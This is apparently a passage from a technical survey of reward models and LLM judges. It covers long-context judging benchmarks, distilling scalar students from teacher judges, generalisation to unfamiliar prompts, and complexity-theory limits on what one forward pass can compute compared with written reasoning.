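A short answer can also be hard to judge if it depends on a long document. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongRewardBench, which tests this with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The benchmark covers seven tasks, including answering questions about documents, summarising them and citing them correctly.

Some generative judges failed completely. In an early test on one task, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0% at 128,000 tokens, where guessing would score 50%. It had probably stopped giving usable verdicts, since a judge that merely misjudged the responses would still be right some of the time. Tang and colleagues found that judges often failed to follow the required output format on long inputs, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. A scalar model can't fail in either way, because it always returns a number.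 This helps it on the benchmark, but a developer gets no warning when the model stops processing the prompt properly.

Subramanian ran newer judges on 243 pairs from this benchmark, with prompts of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The columns for separate lengths cover the 216 pairs that fit within Kev-4B's limit of 65,536 tokens. The last column covers all 243 and counts unanswered pairs as wrong.

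| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 76.3% | 71.2% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 88.9% | 70.8% |
| Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.3% |
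| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 82.7% |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% |

Written reasoning explains little of the gap between the decision models and GPT-5.6. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 is already 10.5 points ahead of Jev, and reasoning adds only 1.4 points (three or four pairs). Opus reasons before it answers but does hardly better than Jev. To explain the gap, I would look first at differences in size or in training on long texts.

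Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 44.4%, but the second figure is only four right out of nine, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The fall between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens is better supported, with 59 pairs at each length.

Some models have low totals because they can't accept the longest inputs. d1-ultra accepts at most 32,000 tokens, so it couldn't answer 92 of the 243 pairs. It scored 45.9% with those pairs counted as wrong and 73.8% on the pairs it did answer.

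The labels may also be imperfect. Tang and colleagues ranked responses with automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, and produced many of the worse responses by removing or altering part of the source text. A careful judge could disagree with some of these rankings, which might partly explain Opus's low score.

### What training repairs

Tang and colleagues also trained judges for long prompts. In the first stage, they found the passages that mattered for a verdict and had a strong model judge the responses from those passages alone. They then put the irrelevant text back and trained a smaller judge to reach the same verdict from the full prompt. In the second stage, they trained the smaller judge to prefer explanations that matched the verdict over ones that didn't.

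For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 87.0% on pairs with 128,000-token prompts, but only from 53.9% to 60.3% at 4,000 tokens. The 25.2% is far below chance, so much of the larger gain probably came from the model giving valid verdicts at all. The two gains also aren't directly comparable because the mix of tasks changes with length. In the full benchmark, questions about a single document make up 45% of the items at 128,000 tokens and only 4% at 4,000.

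Before any long-prompt training, two scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.6% and 50.1% over the benchmark's pairs and harder ranking tasks, compared with 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5% for guessing. Training raised their averages to 50.5% and 52.4%. The better model, Skywork V2, gained 10 points on questions about documents but lost 7 points each on summaries and safety, which contradicts Tang and colleagues' description of the improvement as consistent across all tasks.

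The first training stage suggests a useful method for distillation. A teacher that is unreliable on long prompts can label a shortened version, and the student can learn to give the same verdict from the full prompt. This only works if the shortened version keeps everything that affects the verdict. For example, if a summary is wrong because it omits something from a passage the developer removed, the teacher has no way to detect the omission.

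Padding is also a cleaner test than comparing different items at different lengths, because the question and responses stay the same. A developer can take short prompts on which the teacher's verdict is stable, add irrelevant text to reach 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, and run the student and the teacher again. Comparing each model's new verdict with its original one shows whether the added text affected its judgment.

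## Testing prompts unlike the training data

A developer can only measure a student's agreement with its teacher on prompts collected beforehand, and users will send different ones. Prompts and responses can differ from the training data in several ways:

| What changes | Training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions about cooking and travel | Questions about criminal law |
| Task | Choose the better chat reply | Choose the correct proof |
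| Style of the responses | Short, plain paragraphs | Long answers with headings and lists |
| Criterion | The more detailed answer is better | The user wants a single sentence |

Most tests change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change reduced accuracy. Training a policy against the student also changes the style of the responses the student scores.

Nearly all the figures in this section are accuracies. Two of the studies trained scalar models on a judge's labels, so they come closer than most to measuring distillation.

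### How a student learns the wrong cue

Suppose a teacher compares pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. When only one solution ends by checking its result, the teacher prefers that one 90% of the time (all figures here are invented). The student can also spot real errors, but from these alone it can predict the teacher's choice only 75% of the time. In log-odds, the closing check is worth log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the errors are worth log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If the two signals are independent given the verdict, Bradley–Terry training on these pairs pushes the student to add their values. When the signals conflict, the closing check outweighs the errors by 1.1, so the student always gives the solution with the check a higher score.

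On held-out pairs from the same collection, this student agrees with the teacher 90% of the time. In a new collection, the closing check might accompany the teacher's choice only 45% of the time. The student's agreement would then fall to 45%, although it could have reached 75% by relying on the errors alone. Testing on new prompts from the old collection doesn't expose the problem, because the closing check predicts the teacher's choice just as well there.

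A student that had learned nothing useful would score about 50% on the new pairs. A score clearly below 50% means the student learned a preference that favors the wrong response in those pairs.

A prompted judge has not been fitted to this collection's verdicts. It compares the solutions in each new pair under an instruction to prefer the correct one. It has biases from its own training, but a developer can change the criterion by editing the judge's prompt. A scalar student has no such instructions, so it can respond to a new criterion only if the user's prompt states it.

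### A scalar model that did worse than chance

Mahan and colleagues ran the first clear test in 2024. They trained several Llama 3.1 8B reward models on UltraInteract, a collection of multi-step solutions in mathematics, code and logic. They then tested the models on held-out UltraInteract pairs and on RewardBench's reasoning category, which also consists of mathematics and code.

| Model | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench, reasoning |
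|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | About 94% | Below 50% |
| Verdict-only judge, trained on the same pairs | About 94% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning judge, no extra training | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning judge, trained on the same pairs | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The scalar model's score fell by more than 40 points between two tests of broadly the same subjects. Majority voting raised the reasoning judges' scores by only about 5 points in these experiments, far too little to explain the gap.

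Mahan and colleagues don't identify the cue that misled the scalar model, but it may have been authorship. Only the wrong solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from models, so a scalar model that had learned to favour typical features of model-written solutions would tend to choose the wrong ones.

The verdict-only judge scored at least 20 points higher than the scalar model, and neither reasons in writing, so the lack of written reasoning can't explain the scalar model's fall below chance. Unlike the scalar model, the verdict-only judge receives both responses together, is given an instruction about how to judge them, and keeps the language model's original output layer. Any of these differences could have helped, but it still did worse than the reasoning judge with no extra training.

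Written reasoning did not guarantee good results on new prompts, either. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge on rationales from a model that had been given the right verdict and asked to justify it. This judge matched the best reasoning judge on held-out UltraInteract pairs, but on RewardBench it did worse than the judge with no extra training. The researchers suspect that the rationales were too unlike those the judge would have generated itself. They had trained the best reasoning judge on its own rationales, contrasting those that led to right verdicts with those that led to wrong ones.

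The choice of training data mattered greatly. When Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 pairs about general instructions, the verdict-only judge scored 78.9% on RewardBench overall and the reasoning judge scored 81.9%. The two judges were comparable in the chat, difficult chat and reasoning categories. Reasoning helped most clearly in safety, where the reasoning judge scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%.

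### Does the gap grow as prompts become less familiar?

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar models and reasoning judges on increasingly unfamiliar data. It also started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, a general collection with labels and explanations written by humans. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged each pair ten times. Hong and colleagues dropped the pairs on which it never agreed with the human label, which left about 6,000 pairs.

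A scalar model was trained on the labels, and one judge was trained on the short human explanations. A third model was first trained on QwQ's rationales, using the longest one that reached the correct verdict for each pair, and then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

| Test | Scalar model | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, held out | 75.6% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
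| HelpSteer3, similar but harder and more varied | 71.9% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| RewardBench, all categories | 78.1% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| RewardBench, reasoning only | 80.7% | 76.3% | 85.2% |
| RM-Bench | 68.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

The scalar model scored 80.7% in the category where Mahan and colleagues' scalar model scored below 50%. Both use the same base model and the same kind of output layer, so the earlier low score can't be due to a general weakness of scalar models on new prompts. The training data is the most likely cause.

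The judge with long reasoning outperforms the scalar model on all four benchmarks, but its lead doesn't grow steadily as the data becomes less familiar. The lead is 6.0 points on HelpSteer2, 1.4 on HelpSteer3, 8.3 on RewardBench and 6.8 on RM-Bench. The HelpSteer2 lead may be partly chance, since the percentages imply a test of only 352 pairs. On RM-Bench the lead is 13 points in mathematics and less than 1 point in code, so the subject evidently matters as well as how unfamiliar the prompts are.

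Short reasoning helped little on prompts from outside the judge's own training collection. There, the judge trained on human explanations was about level with the scalar model on HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, and 4 points behind it in RewardBench's reasoning category. It did much better only in RewardBench's safety category, where it scored 88.0% against the scalar model's 76.4%.

Part of the long-reasoning judge's lead may come from its training material. It learned from thousands of rationales written by QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the scalar model learned only from human labels. The filter also removed the pairs that QwQ couldn't judge correctly, which may suit a judge that imitates QwQ. Hong and colleagues attribute the scalar model's weakness partly to its small training set, which had 6,000 pairs, whereas Skywork trained its first scalar models, from 2024, on about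 80,000.

### When the user changes the criterion

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models score highest the response that suits a particular user. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each best answered by a different response. In one example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal response, while a request for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for a long, casual one.

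Each response is the right choice for exactly one version of the prompt, so a general preference for some style can't raise a model's score. A model that ranked the four responses the same way for every version would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time.

Each version of the prompt also has three phrasings. The last column below gives the share of cases in which a judge ranked the four responses the same way for all three phrasings.

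| Judge | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, score from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, score from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

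A scalar model with 8 billion parameters matches a general model nearly thirty times its size overall. It is 1 to 3 points ahead in chat, writing and safety, and 5 points behind in reasoning. The responses to the reasoning tasks are all meant to be correct and differ only in style, so the deficit there doesn't measure how well the models check mathematics.

These results are good evidence that a scalar model can follow a criterion stated in the user's prompt, but weak evidence about written reasoning, because none of the generative judges had to explain its choice before returning a probability, a number or a ranking. Judges that give whole-number scores also often give both responses in a pair the same score, and Zhou and Li count every such tie as an error. With whole-number scores, Llama 3.1 8B got 30.0% of pairs right, below the 50% it would get by guessing without ties.

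Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before each ranking, so the ranking judges' low consistency may come partly from the new order and not only from the new phrasing. High consistency is not always good, since a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

The eight scalar models that Zhou and Li tried vary widely on this test, scoring between 50.0% and 70.0% on pairs. Skywork's older model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.7% and its newer one scores 68.0%, a gain that probably comes from better training data.

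### Chinese law

General preference data may contain little of the knowledge that legal questions require. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,331 response pairs about Chinese law. The tasks range from recalling statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. Automatic scoring against detailed criteria picked the better response in each pair, and the benchmark includes only the pairs where a human annotator agreed with the choice.

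| Judge | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General model, with reasoning | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General model, no reasoning | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model, with reasoning | 80.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | General model, no reasoning | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | General model, with reasoning | 75.7% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 70.9% |
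| RM-R1 7B | Trained to reason about preferences | 68.2% |

The best scalar model scores almost 9 points below Claude Opus 4.7, but written reasoning explains very little of that gap. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested five models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the accuracy of four by 0.6 to 1.7 points and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 0.9. The scalar model built on Qwen3 8B also beats Qwen3 8B used as a judge. Size and legal knowledge are more plausible explanations for Opus's lead.

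The starting model affects scalar models' scores too. The two Skywork V2 models in the table are about the same size, but the one built on Qwen3 scores 7 points higher than the one built on Llama. Qwen's developer is Chinese, so its models may have been trained on more Chinese text.

A trusted reference answer helped much more than reasoning did. It raised Opus's score from 86.9% to 91.8%, GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7% and Qwen3 8B's from 75.7% to 82.3%. When reference answers are available, a developer can use them to improve the teacher's labels before training a student.

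Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether training on legal data would help. GPT-5.2 scored six responses to each legal question against a reference answer. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each question, which gave about 39,000 training pairs. They trained scalar and generative student models on these pairs, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts for the generative ones.

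| Starting model | As a judge, no extra training | Scalar student | Generative student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8% | 72.6% | 70.8% |

The generative student beat the scalar student by 6 points when both started from Qwen3 and lost by 2 when both started from Qwen2.5. The two scalar students reached almost the same accuracy, although their starting models differed by 10 points as judges. Apparently, generative training preserved Qwen3's advantage as a judge, while scalar training made little use of it. With only 6,000 training pairs, the generative student led by 7.7 points on Qwen3 and trailed by 9.2 on Qwen2.5.

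These students also give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in distillation. With reference answers, GPT-5.2 is right on 88.7% of the benchmark's pairs, so the scalar student built on Qwen3 must disagree with it on at least 15.8% of them. The reference answers raise GPT-5.2's accuracy by about half that amount. The students never see those answers, so some of the loss probably comes from missing information rather than missing reasoning.

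### The same student with different labels

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, but *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) changes only the labels. It trains the same scalar student on the same pairs twice, first with GPT-4's verdicts and then with verdicts computed by short Python programs.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 such programs, each based on a written criterion. One scores logical coherence by measuring how much the vocabulary shifts between parts of a response, and subtracts points for contradictions and text that breaks off. Huang, Qiu and Sala used 500 labelled pairs to select the most accurate programs. A statistical model then combined their votes, giving more weight to the programs it estimated to be more reliable. Once written, the programs judge responses without calling a language model.

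Huang, Qiu and Sala trained the student, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They used 20,000 pairs each from Prometheus and JudgeLM's data, which both came with GPT-4's labels. The second column below gives accuracy on test pairs from the same collection, and the rest are RewardBench scores.

| Collection and labels | Same collection | Chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Safety | RewardBench average |
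|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 97.2% | 68.4% | 38.8% | 55.7% | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | 92.2% | 79.3% | 30.0% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 38.8% | 65.1% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | 82.8% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 61.0% | 61.6% |

Replacing GPT-4's labels raised the RewardBench average by 3.60 points for the Prometheus collection and 4.05 for JudgeLM. The results only partly support Huang, Qiu and Sala's claim that the largest gains were in reasoning and safety. With Prometheus, chat rose by 10.9 points, safety by 7.4 and reasoning by 4.9, while difficult chat fell by 8.8. With JudgeLM, reasoning rose by 7.8 points, difficult chat by 5.7 and safety by 2.7, while chat didn't change.

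Students trained on the labels that gave better RewardBench results did worse on the original collections, by 5.0 and 7.5 points. This is expected because GPT-4 also labeled those collections, so the second column roughly measures agreement with GPT-4. The student trained on GPT-4's Prometheus labels matched 97.2% of the labels on familiar pairs, which alone would have made the distillation look successful, but it was right on only 52.2% of RewardBench. It could evidently reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on Prometheus in one forward pass, but what it learned there was of little use on RewardBench.

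The improvement from new labels suggests that the single-pass architecture wasn't all that held the first student back, since both students for a given collection have the same size, output layer, training loss and training pairs. Changing the collection had an even larger effect. With GPT-4's labels throughout, moving from Prometheus to JudgeLM raised the reasoning score by 9.4 points and the safety score by 12.3.

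The experiment doesn't show that architecture is unimportant. The best of the four students averages only 61.6%, and the experiment included no reasoning judge trained on the same labels for comparison. The table also gives only one result per student, and repeated training runs can differ by a few points.

It isn't clear why the programs' labels generalized better. On Prometheus, the programs matched the original labels 88.8% of the time, so they probably changed about one training label in nine. Perhaps their simple rules, such as penalties for responses that are too short or too long, apply more widely than the patterns in GPT-4's verdicts. The 30.0% score in difficult chat fits this explanation, since a student that rewards generally good-looking text would also reward that category's good answers to the wrong request.

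### Holding out whole sources

A developer can estimate how a student will handle unfamiliar prompts by leaving one source of prompts out of training. If the data comes from a coding forum, a medical help desk and a general chat service, the developer trains one student without the medical prompts and another with all three sources, using the same number of pairs for each. Both students then judge the same held-out medical pairs, and the difference in their agreement with the teacher estimates how much agreement drops when prompts are unfamiliar. Repeating this for each source shows whether the drop is similar across sources or concentrated in one.

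New criteria need a different test, and RMGAP's design is a good template. The developer holds two responses fixed, rewrites the user's prompt so that the other response should win, and keeps the pair of prompts only if the teacher reverses its verdict. A student that ignores the change will agree with the teacher on exactly one of the two prompts. Agreement near 50% over many such pairs therefore means that the student has learned a general preference and isn't using what the user asked for.

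## What one forward pass can compute

A scalar reward model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it returns a score. A reasoning judge can perform more by writing them down. Some researchers conclude that no scalar model can match a reasoning judge on hard problems, however it is trained. *Long-form RewardBench*, for example, attributes a supposed limit of about 70% in mathematics to the lack of written reasoning.

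That claim goes well beyond what anyone has proved. The proofs apply to certain problems as inputs grow without limit. The other evidence in this section comes from tests in which models solve problems themselves, and neither the proofs nor the tests measure how often a student agrees with its teacher.

### Fixed depth and growing inputs

Each layer of a transformer computes its output at every position in parallel, using the results of the layer below. A longer input adds parallel computation but no layers. Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and a gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

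The main result, from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), is that one forward pass of a transformer stays within TC⁰ if its depth is fixed and the precision of its numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, list counting, sorting, multiplication and division among the problems in TC⁰. But one pass seems unable to follow a long chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

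An example puzzle has two rules for changing a digit. Rule f sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Rule g sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and leaves 4 and 5 alone. Starting at 5 and applying f, g, g, f, g, f in that order gives 5 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 4 → 5.

If the list contained only f, a circuit could count the f's and skip the intermediate digits. With both rules, order matters. Starting from 3, f then g gives 4, but g then f gives 2. A circuit can still save time by combining neighbouring rules into pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on. Six rules take three rounds and 1,000 rules take ten. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so this method eventually needs more depth than any fixed circuit has.

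NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If the two were equal, constant-depth circuits could follow chains like this one at any length, and the theoretical case against one-pass judges would lose its main example.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. For an input of length n:

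| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | All regular languages, which includes following a chain of n rules like f and g |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites a result that, when a different model is allowed for each input length, a model that takes logarithmically many steps can still solve only problems in TC⁰.

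The gains in the last two rows come from constructions that use idealised attention and a modified form of normalisation. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The limits in the table don't need those idealisations, but the conclusion that a linear number of steps adds computational power assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) includes a proof that a randomised TC⁰ circuit can simulate any chain of thought with a constant number of steps. A judge that writes 150 tokens about every pair, however long the responses, is therefore in the same complexity class as a scalar model. But those 150 extra passes may help a great deal on a real pair, so the classes are a poor guide to performance on inputs of ordinary size. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), longer reasoning improved accuracy on RewardBench for judges with 7 to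 32 billion parameters.

A long rationale also doesn't prove that a judgment needs many sequential steps. Xu and Sato show that a written chain can carry out a computation in steps proportional to the total number of operations, while a model that loops through its layers can do it in iterations proportional to the longest sequence of dependent operations. A judge that checks 100 unrelated dates may write 100 lines, but one pass could in principle check them all in parallel.

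### Solving and checking

A judge doesn't always have to solve the problem. Suppose one response to the digit puzzle writes the correct chain, 5 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 4 → 5, and another writes 5 → 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. The second response gets its third step wrong, because g sends 2 to 3, but each later step follows correctly from the digit before it.

A judge only needs to check each pair of neighbouring digits against the rule that links them to find the error. It can make all six checks at the same time and then test whether they all passed. A chain of 6,000 steps needs more checks but no more depth. If the responses contain only "5" and "4", the judge has no intermediate digits to check and must work through the rules itself.

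Two results on paths through a graph show the same contrast. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves that a transformer of constant depth can check a written path, because it can look up every link in parallel. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a version without the path. The model receives the jumbled links of two chains and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain containing that point. Assuming the usual conjecture, a transformer of any fixed depth that answers immediately must fail on a constant share of cases for some chain length. But a single-layer transformer can solve the task almost perfectly if it writes down one point at a time.

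Many responses show only some of their steps. A solution may contain three lines of algebra followed by "after simplifying, x = 7". If the omitted work takes two or three operations, a single pass may be able to fill it in. If it takes fifty operations, each depending on the one before, the judge is solving the problem again, even though the response looks like a worked solution.

Some bare answers are easy to check. If a response claims that the factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97, the judge can multiply them, and multiplication is in TC⁰. Finding the factors of a large number is much harder than checking them, because there are too many possible factors to try them all. The digit puzzle has only five possible answers, so a judge that could reliably check a bare answer could check all five at once and keep the one that passes. A scalar model that always gave the right digit the highest score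 would have solved the puzzle.

### The ceiling of a task

He et al. define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. They prove that a transformer that runs a fixed number of times can't exceed this ceiling. The result also applies to scalar reward models, since comparing two responses takes two forward passes and a comparison of the scores.

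The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. If a task's ceiling is 70%, a million more labels from a perfect teacher won't take a scalar student of that depth and size above 70%. This is the best support for the strong claim, but only for tasks with a low ceiling, and He and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Kind of task | What a constant-depth circuit can do |
|---|---|
| Inherently serial | Fails on at least some inputs, perhaps very rare ones |
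| Average-case serial | Fails on at least a fixed share of inputs, once they are long enough |
| Maximally serial | Does no better than guessing, once inputs are long enough |

The difference depends on which inputs occur. He and colleagues use a larger relative of the digit puzzle, in which a model must combine a list of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from 60 possibilities. If a version of the conjecture holds, the task is maximally serial for random lists. But if nearly every list has at most three entries that change anything, a constant-depth circuit can find and combine those entries, so a one-pass model could score close to 100% even though the task is still inherently serial.

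Small transformers that He and colleagues trained on the random version solved it at every length up to 128 when they wrote out each intermediate result. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

A second theorem concerns the finished chain of thought. The model produces its answer with one more forward pass, so a constant-depth circuit must be able to compute the answer from the input and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. In discussing this theorem, He and colleagues consider process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They argue, without a separate proof, that a one-pass grader can check a reasoning trace only if each step follows, by a shallow computation, from the input and a limited number of earlier steps. Their argument supports the distinction between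 checking and solving, and it implies that a trace can be too hard for a one-pass grader to check even if it states the right answer.

Results on ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret because the highest accuracy that one forward pass could reach is unknown. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, removing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. But these models had learned to answer from a chain of thought, so removing it could lower their accuracy even on problems that one pass can solve.

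In another of the experiments, Qwen3-32B solved 60% of four-step problems about adding numbers on a 60-hour clock when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 1% when filler replaced the reasoning. Such additions are in TC⁰ at any length, and He and colleagues had expected almost no loss. A large drop without written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a task needs it.

### How much depth real models have

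The theorems don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved one bound without relying on an unproved conjecture, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) applies it to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The bound guarantees failure only if the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits, which is far longer than any prompt a judge will receive.

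Another approach is to count the sequential operations that an architecture allows between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) formalised this count in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* and published a tool that computes upper limits on it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a limit of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B at an input length of 256,000 tokens. That many operations would be ample for most grading, but the limit is weak evidence of how many useful reasoning steps a trained model performs.

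Models manage far fewer steps in experiments. In tests by He and colleagues, small transformers without a chain of thought correctly tracked about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These models received the correct intermediate result at every position during training. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) gave models only the final answers to path-finding problems. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned strategies with up to five hidden planning steps, and GPT-5.4 managed seven from a few examples in its prompt. The strategies learned with up to five steps also worked on problems that needed up to eight.

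On more ordinary questions, recent models can do many tasks without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5 succeeds this way half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes, which corresponds to roughly 1,500 tokens of reasoning by the older model o3-mini. This estimated task length doubles every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691). A scalar model built on a stronger language model may therefore replace judges that once needed to write out their reasoning, although most scalar models are much smaller than GPT-5.5.

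Some models also have unused capacity within a single pass. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of fairly easy competition problems without reasoning. Adding meaningless filler before the answer, or repeating the problem, raised this to 51%. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in parallel but no extra depth, so the gain doesn't conflict with the theory. A developer could try repeating the prompt and response in a scalar model's input, which still takes much less compute than writing a rationale.

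### What training fails to find

Even if a circuit that solves the task exists, training may never find it. This matters for distillation because a student usually learns only from the teacher's final verdicts.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer immediately, using only the final answer as the training target. The models did no better than chance on any of the four types of rearrangement problem, even modular addition with only eight numbers. Models trained with the running total at every position learned modular addition. Both sets of models had the same architecture, so the failure came from the training signal, not a lack of depth.

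Even good intermediate labels weren't always enough. On another problem with a ceiling of 100%, models without a chain reached only 25%. They learned the part of the answer they could get by counting and guessed the rest. Judging only by its answers, such a model appears to have reached a limit of one-pass computation.

These were small models trained from scratch. A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned much about mathematics and code, so it may not need to discover the method from verdicts. Still, a scalar student's failure could mean that it learned too little from the verdicts. A developer could test this by also training the student to predict which line of each solution the teacher objects to first. The student would still score responses in one pass.

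Reasoning judges can also fail to learn. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. A simplified one-layer transformer learned to follow a chain step by step when enough training examples started near the end of the chain. With too few of these easy examples, learning became infeasible as the chains grew longer. In theory, then, a reasoning judge can do better than a scalar reward model, but training on verdicts is not guaranteed to teach it to do so.

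### Short answers and written reasoning

Kurtulush tested whether models need sequential steps on familiar benchmarks. He used Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, none of which has a hidden reasoning phase. Each model answered 800 questions from each benchmark twice, once within 32 tokens (64 for MATH) and once with up to 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer.

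The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. The last two columns convert them to accuracy on pairs of responses, assuming that a judge guesses whenever it can't solve the problem.

| Benchmark | Short answer | With reasoning | Judging pairs, short | Judging pairs, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 39.9% | 93.8% | 70% | 97% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 31.9% | 87.3% | 66% | 94% |
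| MMLU, knowledge in 57 subjects | 82.0% | 84.4% | 91% | 92% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 94.5% | 95.2% | 97% | 98% |

Across the three models, reasoning added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC. The conversion suggests that a judge's accuracy would differ by about half as much. It assumes that the judge gets no help from the steps in the responses, so the true gap could be even smaller.

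Kurtulush also grouped the mathematics problems by an estimate of how many steps they need, based on the number of equations for MATH and of calculator operations for GSM8K:

| 32-billion-parameter model | 1 step | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, short answer | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| MATH, with reasoning | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K, short answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
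| GSM8K, with reasoning | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

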